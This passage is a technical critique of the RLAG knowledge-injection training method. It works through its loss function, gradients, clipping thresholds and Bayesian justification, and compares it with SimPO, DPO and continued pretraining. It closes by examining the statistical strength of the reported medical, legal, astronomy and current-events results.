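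As written, the formula for picking answers sums log-probabilities without dividing by length, while the loss averages them per token. Short options are therefore more likely to become the naive answer, which the loss then pushes down. In the invented AlphaFold example from earlier, the closed-book pick is "OpenAI", although "Google DeepMind" has the higher average.

Because the program picks answers with the current weights, the teacher changes during training. Meng and colleagues instead trained SimPO on a fixed set of pairs, generated in a single pass even when the answers came from the model itself. Nie and colleagues expect the changing teacher to be an advantage. They argue that once the model has absorbed some of the documents, it should also answer other questions better when given documents, so later rounds have better answers to learn from. The answers may not improve, however,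 because a model that has learned something false from a misleading passage also carries it into the next round.

Training takes few weight updates. Nie and colleagues ran five passes over the questions, with six to nine iterations per pass and two updates per iteration. The medical task has 10,178 training questions and used nine iterations per pass, for a total of 90 updates on batches of 1,024 questions. Nine batches of that size cover most of the training set, so the two updates in an iteration must reuse most of the same questions. Each question therefore affects about ten updates, but its answers are picked only five times. The SFT baseline on the same task made about 400 updates on batches of 128.

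Each update takes a lot of compute because of the scoring. For Llama 3.1 8B on the medical task, RLAG took 34 GPU hours, compared with 6 for SFT and 4 for CPT. Nie and colleagues suggest that faster inference software would speed up the scoring.

### The loss and its gradient

Write $A_z$ for the average log-probability per token of a passage read on its own, $A_w$ for that of the augmented answer with the passages in the prompt, and $A_l$ for that of the naive answer without them. If $s$ is the number that goes into the sigmoid, the loss for one question is

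$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLAG}}=-\log\sigma(s),$$

$$s=\beta_z\sum_{z\in Z_x}A_z+\min(\beta A_w,\,\epsilon_1)-\max(\beta A_l,\,\epsilon_2)-\gamma.$$

The loss printed in the main text has a stray bracket. The derivation in the appendix shows that the whole sum belongs inside the sigmoid. The sum over passages is the document term $r_z$. The constants $\beta_z$ and $\beta$ weight the document term and the two answer terms, $\gamma$ is the margin from SimPO, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the thresholds for reward clipping.

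If neither threshold is active, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr)\left[\sum_{z\in Z_x}\frac{\beta_z}{|z|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)+\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,Z_x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right].$$

The gradient weight $1-\sigma(s)$, which also appears in SimPO, is close to one when $s$ is very negative and close to zero when $s$ is large. Each term inside the bracket acts on a different probability.

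The document term raises the probability of every retrieved passage, whether or not the passage helps answer the question. This probability is computed without the question in the context, and the term's gradient is the CPT gradient multiplied by a constant. For the AlphaFold question, the snippet about the Nasdaq gets the same weight as the one about AlphaFold 3.

The augmented term raises the probability of $y_w$ when the passages are in the prompt. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on an open-book question, with the model's own answer as the target.

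The naive term lowers the probability of $y_l$ when the passages are absent. The two terms that raise probabilities have gradients that shrink to zero as a token's probability approaches one. The naive term's gradient does not shrink as the token becomes less likely, and a log-probability can fall without limit, so either the gradient weight or the clipping has to stop the decrease.

Clipping removes the gradient from the augmented term once the scaled log-probability of $y_w$ rises above $\epsilon_1$, because the minimum then returns the constant $\epsilon_1$. It likewise removes the gradient from the naive term once the scaled log-probability of $y_l$ falls below $\epsilon_2$. Nie and colleagues describe the thresholds as limits on probabilities, but the loss applies them after taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta/|y|$, so both must be negative to work as intended. An $\epsilon_1$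 of zero or more would never clip anything, and an $\epsilon_2$ of zero or more would remove the naive term's gradient from the start. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\epsilon_1=-0.05$, the augmented term would stop contributing a gradient once the tokens of $y_w$ had a typical probability of about 0.9.

The paper does not give the clipping thresholds $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, although its hyperparameter tables list the margin, batch size, iterations per pass, gradient accumulation and gradient norm for every model and task. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to reproduce the method, since removing the clipping made the model worse on medical and legal questions.

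The margin is a constant, so it has no gradient of its own and affects training only through the gradient weight.

### A worked training step

The weights $\beta_z$ and $\beta$ depend on the outcome of the picking step:

$$(\beta_z,\beta)=\begin{cases}(0.2,\;0.5) & \text{if } y_w\neq y_l,\\(0.5,\;0) & \text{if } y_w=y_l.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the two answers differ and neither threshold is active. The search returned three passages, whose tokens have an average log-probability of −2. The augmented answer averages −0.1 with the passages in the prompt, and the naive answer averages −1.0 without them. The margin is 0.8, the value Nie and colleagues used in ten of their twelve combinations of model and task.

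| Part of the loss | Average log-probability | Coefficient | Contribution to $s$ | Approximate push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passages | −2.0 | 3 × 0.2 | −1.20 | +0.43 |
| Augmented answer $y_w$ | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Naive answer $y_l$ | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.50 | −0.26 |
| Margin $\gamma$ | | | −0.80 | 0 |
| Total | | | −1.55 | |

With $s=-1.55$, the sigmoid is 0.175, the loss is 1.74 and the gradient weight is 0.825. The last column estimates how strongly each term pushes on the network's raw scores for the tokens concerned. It multiplies the coefficient by 0.825 and by one minus the token probability, assuming every token in a text has the same probability. The augmented term is about a tenth as strong as the document term and a sixth as strong as the naive term, because the model is already nearly certain of $y_w$ when it can read the passages. Nie and colleagues also say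 that the open-book probability is already high and that pushing it further risks overfitting.

The figures are totals for each text. Dividing by length spreads the push on a 200-token passage over 200 tokens and the push on a three-token answer over only three. Before accounting for token probabilities, a token in the answer has about 170 times the weight of a token in one of the passages. Nie and colleagues criticise CPT for treating every token in a document as equally important, but RLAG's document term also treats them equally.

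#### A margin of 8

For both Llama models on the medical task, Nie and colleagues set $\gamma=8$. The same example then gives $s=-8.75$ and a gradient weight of 0.9998. When $s$ is this negative, $-\log\sigma(s)$ is almost exactly $-s$, and the loss becomes a weighted sum of the ordinary losses from earlier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLAG}}\approx\gamma+\beta_z\sum_{z\in Z_x}\ell_{\text{CPT}}(z)+\beta\,\ell_{\text{SFT}}\bigl((x,Z_x),y_w\bigr)-\beta\,\ell_{\text{SFT}}(x,y_l).$$

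This loss is continued pretraining on the passages, plus supervised fine-tuning on the open-book question, minus supervised fine-tuning on the model's own closed-book answer. The sigmoid no longer gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that weighting important for keeping a model from degenerating. In RLAG, clipping is therefore almost the only limit on the naive (closed-book) term.

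In SimPO, the gradient weight falls to one half when the preferred answer's average log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta$. Meng and colleagues used $\beta$ of 2.0 or 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6 in their four main experiments, so the required lead was between 0.12 and 0.8. With RLAG's $\beta$ of 0.5, even the smaller margin of 0.8 requires a lead of 1.6, and the margin of 8 requires a lead of 16.

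The document term is always negative, so it increases the required lead further. In the worked example it acts like an additional margin of 1.2, which brings the required leads to 4.0 and 18.4. To reach a lead of 18.4, the naive answer's tokens would need a typical probability of about one in a hundred million. If training lowered the naive answer's average log-probability to −4 and left everything else in the example unchanged, RLAG with the smaller margin would still have a gradient weight of 0.51. For the same two answers, SimPO with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ would have a gradient weight of about 0.001, so the pair would have almost no further effect on training.

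The difference affects the overall step size less than one might expect from these numbers. Nie and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same factor changes little. The weight mainly determines which questions in a batch count for more, and with $\gamma=8$ they all count about equally.

Meng and colleagues varied the margin in SimPO. A larger margin increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They tested margins only up to 1.6, and on chat answers, so their results don't show what a margin of 8 does to a model learning facts. RLAG's learning rate of $10^{-5}$ is also 10 to 33 times the rates they used, and they credited a small learning rate with keeping the model close to its starting point.

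### When the two answers agree

If the model picks the same option with and without the passages, there is no preference between answers to train on, so the rule sets $\beta$ to zero. Only the document term still has a gradient, and its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5. With the three passages from the example and a margin of 0.8, $s$ is about −3.8 and the gradient weight is 0.978. The gradient on each passage is about three times as large as when the answers differ. For these questions, a round of RLAG is CPT on the retrieved passages.

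The rule therefore trains hardest on passages that made no difference to the answer, either because the model already knew the fact or because the search found nothing useful. The extra training does little for that question, although the passages may contain other facts the model lacks.

Nie and colleagues tested the rule by fixing both weights for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from 34.8 to 32.9 per cent on the medical questions, from 41.9 to 32.5 on the legal ones and from 51.3 to 48.7 on astronomy. The paper does not report the fixed values, and each figure comes from a single run. The legal test has only 117 questions, so the largest drop is 11 questions. Accuracy fell on all three tasks, which is some evidence that the rule helps.

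RLAG never checks $y_w$ against an answer key, so the answers given with and without the passages can agree and still be wrong, or differ even though the passages didn't help. This leaves five possible cases.

| Closed-book pick | Pick with passages | Effect of the answer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Same option | None |
| Wrong | Right | Lower a wrong answer, reinforce the right one |
| Right | Wrong | Lower the right answer, reinforce a wrong one |
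| Wrong | Same option | None |
| Wrong | Another wrong option | Lower one wrong answer, reinforce another |

The method depends on the passages correcting wrong answers much more often than they spoil right ones. Suppose a model correctly guesses "Google DeepMind" for the AlphaFold question, but the search returns only the two irrelevant snippets. If the model then switches to "OpenAI", the naive term lowers the closed-book probability of the correct answer. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that RLAG depends on search quality, but don't report how often the passages corrected or spoiled an answer. The legal task should suffer least, since its passages come with the dataset.

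Nie and colleagues found that using the answer key as $y_w$ did worse than using the model's own picks on all three tasks they tested. Letting the model choose therefore seems to have some value beyond saving annotation.

### Two answers under two prompts

DPO and SimPO score both answers under the same prompt, so their losses compare $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ with $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. RLAG scores the preferred answer given the documents $Z_x$ and the dispreferred answer without them, so it compares $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,Z_x)$ with $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$.

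This removes the theoretical justification for DPO, because the sum $Z(x)$ cancels only when both answers have the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also show that preferences don't change when the same quantity, dependent only on the prompt, is added to both rewards, but RLAG adds the document term, which does not depend on either answer, to the preferred side alone. SimPO defines the average log-probability as the reward, so RLAG can borrow its form without contradiction, but the sigmoid no longer gives the probability that one answer is better than the other. In the worked example, the sigmoid is 0.175 even though the augmented answer leads by 0.9 in average log-probability.

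The goal is a model that gives the better answer without the documents, yet no term in RLAG's loss directly raises $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. Suppose that in the example the augmented answer has a closed-book average of −3.0 and the naive answer has −1.0. The closed-book model ranks the pair wrongly by 2.0, but RLAG's loss does not include the −3.0. SimPO's loss on the same two answers, both scored closed-book with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.8$, would have a gradient weight of 0.86. It would directly push up the closed-book probability of $y_w$, about ten times as hard as RLAG pushes up its open-book probability.

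Nie and colleagues chose not to train $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ directly because they want the model to do more than reproduce answers, which SFT can already teach. In their account, the document term supplies the knowledge and the answer terms only steer the training. Leaving $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ out of the loss may also reduce the risk that the model memorises a string of words for each training question. The drawback is that the closed-book probability of the right answer can rise only indirectly.

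The naive term can raise the correct answer's probability indirectly. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so lowering one raises the total of the rest. In the AlphaFold example, the closed-book model gives the token "OpenAI" a probability of 0.4 and the first token of "Google DeepMind" 0.35. If training cuts "OpenAI" to 0.1 and the remaining tokens keep their relative sizes, each grows by half, and the first token of "Google DeepMind" rises to 0.53. But most of the increase goes to tokens that were already likely, whether or not they are correct. If the correct answer had started at 0.02 and another wrong option at 0.33, they would end at 0.03 and 0.5, and the model's closed-book answer would change to the other wrong option.

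In the next pass over the questions, that option becomes $y_l$ and the naive term lowers its probability in turn. With five passes and at most four wrong options, RLAG could in principle reach the right answer to a training question by elimination, without the model learning anything from the passages. When the closed-book pick matches $y_w$, the switching rule turns the answer terms off. Elimination helps on a new question only if lowering a wrong answer's probability on one question also lowers it on others, and the freed probability may go to words that are not among the options.

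The same network answers with and without documents, so a step that raises the open-book probability of $y_w$ may also raise its closed-book probability through the shared weights. But it may just as well teach the model to read passages more closely, which doesn't help when there are no passages to read. In the worked example, the push on the open-book probability is also the weakest of the three, and clipping can remove it entirely.

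The model therefore has to learn most of the knowledge through the document term. This assumes that a model that assigns the passages higher probability will also answer more as if it had just read them.

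## Making the retrieved documents more probable

The document term trains the model to predict the retrieved passages with no question before them. Nie and colleagues argue from probability theory that this also makes the good answer more likely. In their derivation, the model first draws a document from memory and then answers from it.

### The derivation

If a model worked this way, the probability of the augmented answer $y_w$ to a bare question $x$ would be a sum over every possible document $z$:

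$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=\sum_{z}\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,z)\,\pi_\theta(z\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ is the probability of drawing $z$ for this question, and $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,z)$ is the probability of the answer when the model has $z$. Nie and colleagues assume that the answer is almost impossible given any document outside the retrieved set $Z_x$, so they keep only the retrieved passages in the sum. Training has to raise one of the two factors to raise $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. They say that $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,z)$ is already high, so training has to raise $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$.

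They consider $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ too expensive to optimise directly. Instead they raise the *prior* $\pi_\theta(z)$, the probability of the document before any question. Bayes' rule relates the two. Write $m(z)$ for the product of the prior $\pi_\theta(z)$ and the probability $\pi_\theta(x\mid z)$ of the question given the document, and $R(z)$ for the sum of these products over all other documents. Then

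$$\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=\frac{m(z)}{m(z)+R(z)}.$$

If $\pi_\theta(z)$ rises and nothing else changes, $m(z)$ grows while $R(z)$ stays the same, so the *posterior* $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ rises as well. Its derivative with respect to the prior is

$$\frac{R(z)\,\pi_\theta(x\mid z)}{\bigl(m(z)+R(z)\bigr)^2},$$

which is positive if the question is possible given $z$ and given at least one other document.

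This is equivalent to the formula in the paper's appendix. The main text replaces $R(z)$ with a sum over only the documents outside $Z_x$, which gives a different result whenever the search returns more than one passage. The appendix formula is correct for the posterior of a single passage, because that passage also competes with the other retrieved passages. The main-text formula is the derivative of the total posterior of all the retrieved passages. That total is arguably more useful, since it hardly matters which of several helpful passages the model draws. But it stops rising if the search has already found everything relevant, because the sum over the remaining documents is then zero. Nie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a large collection contains at least one relevant snippet that the search missed.

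### A worked example

Suppose the AlphaFold question has probability 0.01 given the AlphaFold snippet, and the snippet has a prior of 0.001. The product is 0.00001. Suppose the corresponding products for all other documents sum to 0.0001.

| Change in the priors | Product for the snippet | Sum for all other documents | Posterior of the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.091 |
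| The snippet's prior doubles | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.167 |
| Every document's prior doubles | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.091 |

If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 when it draws the snippet and never otherwise, doubling the snippet's prior raises the probability of the right answer from 0.08 to 0.15. Doubling every prior has no effect, because the increases cancel.

A language model spreads its probability over all possible texts, most of which have nothing to do with AlphaFold. Training on a set of technology news can therefore make every document in the set more probable at the expense of unrelated text, in which case the snippet gains little on the documents it competes with. Priors over a fixed list of documents could not all rise this way, because they have to add up to one.

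### Whether language models work this way

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes the probability of the next token from the question and its weights, without first sampling a document. The sum over documents is correct for a model that writes out a passage and then answers. For a model that answers at once, $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ is a separate prediction, and the training loss does not force it to equal the sum.

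Taken literally, the derivation also implies that training works far better than it does. A 200-token passage with an average log-probability of −2 has a total log-probability of −400. Doubling the passage's probability adds only 0.69 to that total, or about 0.0035 per token. If training raised the average to −1.5, the passage would become about $10^{43}$ times more probable. Unless its competitors gained almost exactly as much, its posterior would be close to one, and light continued pretraining (CPT) would give nearly perfect closed-book answers. Yet the Gemini models that Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab trained for 40 passes over Wikipedia articles answered 11 per cent of the questions. The reversal curse is an even clearer counterexample, because a model can learn a sentence well and still almost never answer a question that asks for the same fact in reverse.

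Even much stronger models sometimes violate the law of total probability when they have time to reason. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven frontier models short sets of records and asked, in separate calls, for the probability of an event, the probability of each state of a hidden variable, and the probability of the event given each state. The hidden variable might be whether a news source is careful, which the model had to infer from the source's track record. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the probabilities calculated from their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. On claims that combined several facts and came with only verbal descriptions of the odds, Haiku's average gap was 0.80 in log-odds, equivalent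 to the difference between 50 and 69 per cent.

The test used stated probabilities about variables with two or three states, so it is only indirect evidence about RLAG. RLAG needs the identity to hold over thousands of passages, in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that score each option without reasoning. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models update their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule, which suggests that small models are the least likely to follow it.

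The assumption that the answer is almost impossible without a retrieved passage is also wrong for multiple-choice tests. Before any training, and with no documents, the three models in the RLAG experiments answered 24 to 30 per cent of the current-events questions and 47 to 51 per cent of the astronomy questions correctly. If the other documents in the worked example give the right answer an average probability of 0.2 instead of zero, doubling the snippet's prior raises the answer's probability from 0.26 to 0.32, a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.07. In general, the gain is the change in a passage's posterior times the difference between the answer's probability with that passage and without it. That difference is zero or negative for a passage that does not help, such as the one about the Nasdaq.

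The derivation is also somewhat doubtful here, because it requires both that a relevant snippet exists outside the retrieved set and that the answer is almost impossible given that snippet. The medical task's collection is 18 textbooks, which presumably describe common diseases many times, so three retrieved passages will often leave out others that support the same answer.

The appendix also assumes that the weight change raises $\pi_\theta(z)$ and leaves all other distributions unchanged. Real training steps change other distributions too, since the same weights determine $\pi_\theta(x\mid z)$, $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,z)$ and the probability of every other document. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect these side effects. In its mathematical model, a network stores facts as frequency information attached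 to individual tokens, so a new fact can disturb an old one that shares tokens with it.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tests most directly whether raising $\pi_\theta(z)$ is enough, by tracking factual accuracy during CPT. The loss on the documents kept improving while accuracy on the facts peaked and then fell, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss rarely had the most reliable knowledge. The study recommends testing the model on questions to decide when to stop training. RLAG's clipping does not help with this problem, because it limits only the two answer terms, not the document term.

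### Training the posterior directly

Training $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ may not take too much compute. Computing the exact posterior over a whole collection would, but a language model can also score a passage as a continuation of the question, with almost the same compute as scoring the passage alone. Training on that score is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the question as input and the passage as target. Unlike the document term, this ties the passage to the question.

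*Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) gives some reason to think this would work. It fine-tuned models to predict text given a preceding context, and found that they forgot less than with standard fine-tuning and learned facts no worse. The proposed explanation is that the context keeps the model from learning statistics of the training text that aren't useful later. The contexts were not exam questions, so the result may not carry over to RLAG.

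*RING* (2026), short for Retrieval-Internalized Generation, makes the sum over documents much more realistic. It cuts documents into fragments of three consecutive sentences, labels each with its document's title, and uses CPT to store them in a dedicated part of the network while the rest stays frozen. Unlike RLAG's models, the trained model has a search step, in which it writes fragments from its own weights instead of fetching them from an index. In such a system, $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the right fragment, so a higher value puts the right text in the model's context more often.

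### Continued pretraining on selected passages

Without the derivation, the document term is still a reasonable training signal, because it is CPT on passages that the training questions select. Adding up its gradient over one pass through the questions gives

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{CPT}}(z),\qquad w(z)=\sum_{x:\,z\in Z_x}\beta_z(x)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(s_x)\bigr],$$

if the changes in the weights during the pass are small. Here $s_x$ is the number inside the sigmoid for question $x$, and $\beta_z(x)$ is 0.5 if the two answers match and 0.2 if they differ. A passage that no question retrieves has a weight of zero. A passage that many questions retrieve has a large one.

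With the numbers from the previous section's worked training step, a passage retrieved for one question with differing answers has a weight of 0.17. A passage retrieved for ten questions, seven with matching answers, has a weight of about 3.9, over 20 times as much. The sigmoid hardly reduces this difference, because $s_x$ cannot rise above $-\gamma$ when the answers match. With a margin of 0.8, the factor $1-\sigma(s_x)$ therefore never falls below 0.69, however well the model has learned the passage.

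Compared with CPT on the whole collection, this scheme could help by leaving out irrelevant text, repeating the useful text more often, and mixing the text with questions.

How much of a collection RLAG leaves out depends on the task. The legal task has 93.1 million tokens of text and 954 training questions, so even at 1,000 tokens of passages per question, RLAG would train on about 1 per cent of the collection. Nie and colleagues attribute CPT's poor results on this task to forgetting caused by the volume of legal text, and selection alone would avoid much of that. The current-events collection has only 51,500 tokens. With 1,300 training questions and up to 1,000 retrieved tokens each, the searches probably reach nearly every passage. The document term then leaves out almost nothing and raises the probability of the whole collection, as in the last row of the worked example.

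On current events, the main difference from ordinary CPT is repetition. At 1,000 tokens per question, one pass puts 1.3 million tokens through the document term, 25 times the size of the collection. If the snippets are usually as short as the three in the AlphaFold example, it is closer to four times. Over five passes, an average passage therefore appears roughly 20 to 125 times, or about twice as often if the two updates in each iteration reuse the same questions. In the CPT baseline, each passage appeared five times, once per pass. Nie and colleagues did not run CPT on the same passages with the same repetition, so the extra exposure may account for some of RLAG's lead.

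Lee and colleagues' models began to overfit after about 20 exposures, unless large batches diluted the documents with general text. RLAG's batches contain only material from the domain, so making them large may protect less against overfitting.

*NLP From Scratch Without Large-Scale Pretraining* (2021) is a precedent for mixing documents with questions. It used a task's examples as search queries to retrieve a small part of a general corpus, then trained a model from scratch on the retrieved text and the task together. Allen-Zhu and Li found that questions helped recall when mixed into pretraining but not when added afterwards, which also favours joint training over CPT followed by SFT. RLAG may benefit less, because its answer terms reinforce an answer only when the passages are in the prompt, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's questions trained the model to produce right answers from memory.

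### Evidence for choosing what to train on

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, provide some of the best evidence that selecting documents helps. They use Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on each of its weights. When they chose documents by their loss, a common method, continual pre-training lowered this measure for the weights that had mattered most. Their method instead compares the gradients of candidate documents and picks a varied set. In tests on medical text with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 1 billion tokens selected this way were better for both learning the domain and keeping old abilities than 10 billion tokens of a method that mixes in general text to limit forgetting.

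Their explanation is less certain than the result, because the selection rule also favors large gradients on the sensitive weights it is meant to protect. The rule does not use the questions either, so the result supports selection in general rather than RLAG's way of selecting.

Other methods choose tokens within a document. *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (Hu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why training on all tokens equally wastes effort. After "The UK Prime Minister is", a slightly outdated model may already assign a fairly high probability to "Rishi", since Rishi Sunak was a well-known politician. It will always assign a low probability to "Reports" at the start of the next sentence, because almost any word could come there. The uninformative word "Reports" therefore has the larger loss and often the larger gradient.

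Hu and colleagues trained a small model to weight each token in a document so that one training step with those weights would most improve another small model's answers to questions about the document. They used these weights to train models of up to 6 billion parameters on streams of news and Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning with equal weights barely improved the answers, even with a tuned learning rate, while the learned weights improved them substantially on all three datasets. Names and numbers were the most likely to get high weights, but weighting tokens by part of speech alone worked poorly, so the context of each word matters.

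*Train-Attention* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2024) used a similar method and compared it with *Rho-1* (2024), which scores tokens with a reference model and trains only on those with high scores. *Rho-1* raised accuracy on maths problems by up to 30 percentage points after CPT on mathematical web text. Seo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for up to 30 passes on 500 short documents, then tested it on 500 facts from those documents that it could not recall before training and 500 other facts that it could. The table shows each method's results after the pass where it did best on the new facts.

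| Tokens that count in the loss | New facts learned (%) | Old facts kept (%) | Best pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 11.5 | 81.7 | 16 |
| Chosen by *Rho-1* | 14.1 | 82.2 | 18 |
| Weighted by the trained model | 42.9 | 89.8 | 4 |
| Only the token with the tested fact | 54.7 | 90.0 | 17 |

The test favours learned weights, because the weighting model was trained on 4,166 documents paired with facts of a similar form, and the answers were mostly single tokens. Still, the gap between 14 and 43 per cent suggests that the parts of a document that matter are best identified by whether they help answer questions, and that loss alone identifies them poorly.

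RLAG applies that idea to whole passages, not to the tokens within them. Its training questions and retrieved passages provide most of what a token-weighting model requires, but the model would also require the correct answers, which RLAG doesn't use.

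## What the RLAG experiments found

The derivation gives little reason to expect RLAG to beat plain fine-tuning, so the case for the method depends on its test results. Nie and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. They compared RLAG with the untrained model, SFT on the training questions and answers, CPT on the documents, and CPT followed by SFT.

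### Tasks and measures

| Task | Test questions | Training questions | Documents (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1,273 from US medical licensing exams | 10,178 from the same exams | 18 textbooks (17.3 million) |
| Law | 117 from past US bar exams | 954 from the same exams | Legal texts (93.1 million) |
| Astronomy | 152 from the MMLU benchmark | 2,000 written by language models | Wikipedia (3.1 million) |
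| Current events | 162 written by GPT-4 Turbo | 1,300 written by GPT-4 Turbo | Wikipedia (51,500) |

For astronomy, the researchers used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to extract keywords from questions on the subject, then collected Wikipedia text on those keywords. If the keywords came from the test questions, the collection was built around the topics of the test. The researchers did remove training questions that shared a three-word sequence with a test question. The current-events text covers US events of 2024 and 2025, the 2024 Summer Olympics and the 2025 German election. It is the cleanest test of learning new facts because all these events happened after the models' training data ended.

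The researchers tested the models without documents, scoring the answer options as in RLAG's closed-book picking step. If the top-scoring option was right, they asked the model to explain it, and GPT-4 Turbo and Grok-3 each judged whether the explanation was correct and logical. The "win rate" is the share of all test questions that a model answered correctly and explained well enough for the judge, so it can't exceed the accuracy.

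### Accuracy

The last column of this table converts RLAG's lead over the best alternative, including the untrained model, into a number of test questions.

| Task and model | Untrained (%) | SFT (%) | CPT (%) | CPT+SFT (%) | RLAG (%) | RLAG's lead (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 19 of 1,273 |
| Medicine, Qwen2 7B | 25.8 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 29.4 | about 22 |
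| Medicine, Llama 3.2 3B | 26.2 | 30.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 29.7 | about −6 |
| Law, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 37.6 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 3 of 117 |
| Law, Qwen2 7B | 34.2 | 31.6 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 40.2 | 6 |
| Law, Llama 3.2 3B | 34.2 | 33.3 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 3 |
| Astronomy, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 49.3 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 3 of 152 |
| Astronomy, Qwen2 7B | 50.7 | 53.9 | 48.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 | −1 |
| Astronomy, Llama 3.2 3B | 49.3 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 | 52.0 | 3 |
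| Current events, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 35.8 | 54.9 | 31 of 162 |
| Current events, Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 32.1 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 48.8 | 23 |
| Current events, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 27.2 | 37.0 | 16 |

RLAG scored highest in ten of the twelve rows, but its lead was large only on current events. On law, Nie and colleagues report a lead of 3.5 to 5.2 points over the best baseline, but they leave the untrained model out of that comparison. All three kinds of plain fine-tuning made both Llama models worse at law, so the untrained model is the strongest baseline. RLAG beat it by three questions in each case, which is too few to show a real difference. Even if Llama 3.1 8B still got right every question it had answered correctly before training, a three-question gap in either direction would arise by chance one time in four.

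On medicine, Llama 3.1 8B answered 19 more questions correctly when trained with RLAG than with CPT followed by SFT, a lead of 1.5 points. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.9 points if the two runs are independent. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question is more precise. Even then, the lead would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than roughly 94 questions, and two separately trained models probably differ on more than that.

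RLAG's gain over the untrained model, 7.2 points or 92 questions, is too large to be luck. SFT gained 4.6 points without seeing a textbook, so the documents probably account for less than half of RLAG's gain. But SFT learned from the correct answers, and RLAG matched it without them, which is useful for a developer who has exam questions but no solutions.

The 31-question gap between RLAG and the best baseline on current events with Llama 3.1 8B is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two had no correct answers in common, which is the least favourable case, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

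All of the small leads are probably inflated because the researchers report the best result from a grid search, which trains the model with many combinations of settings and keeps one. They do not say whether they chose it on the validation questions or the test questions. They also list three random seeds but give only one number per method, with no spread. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five would be about 2.3 points above the average run, nearly the whole gap on law. The trained baselines benefit from the same selection, but the untrained model has only one score.

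### Medical scores near chance

The medical questions have five options, so guessing gives 20 per cent. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,273 test questions in the usual way, putting the options in the prompt and asking it to choose one. The model scored 52.4 per cent without further training, almost 18 points above its score after RLAG. If their version of the exam had four options, guessing would give 25 per cent, which could explain only a small part of the difference.

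Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that cloze scoring, which joins each option to the question separately, never shows the model the other options. Many medical questions make little sense without them. One question in the RLAG paper describes an injection that numbs a nerve during childbirth and asks which "of the following structures" the same nerve supplies. The nerve supplies several structures, and the model has to assign a probability to "External anal sphincter" without being shown that the alternatives include the skin of the thigh.

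The score also depends on how common an option's wording is. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes this as a confusion between how likely a text is as language and how likely it is as the answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also describes the bias of raw log-probabilities towards short options, which affects the test as well as the training. Cloze scoring removes the effect of option order and letter labels, but it measures something people rarely ask of a chatbot.

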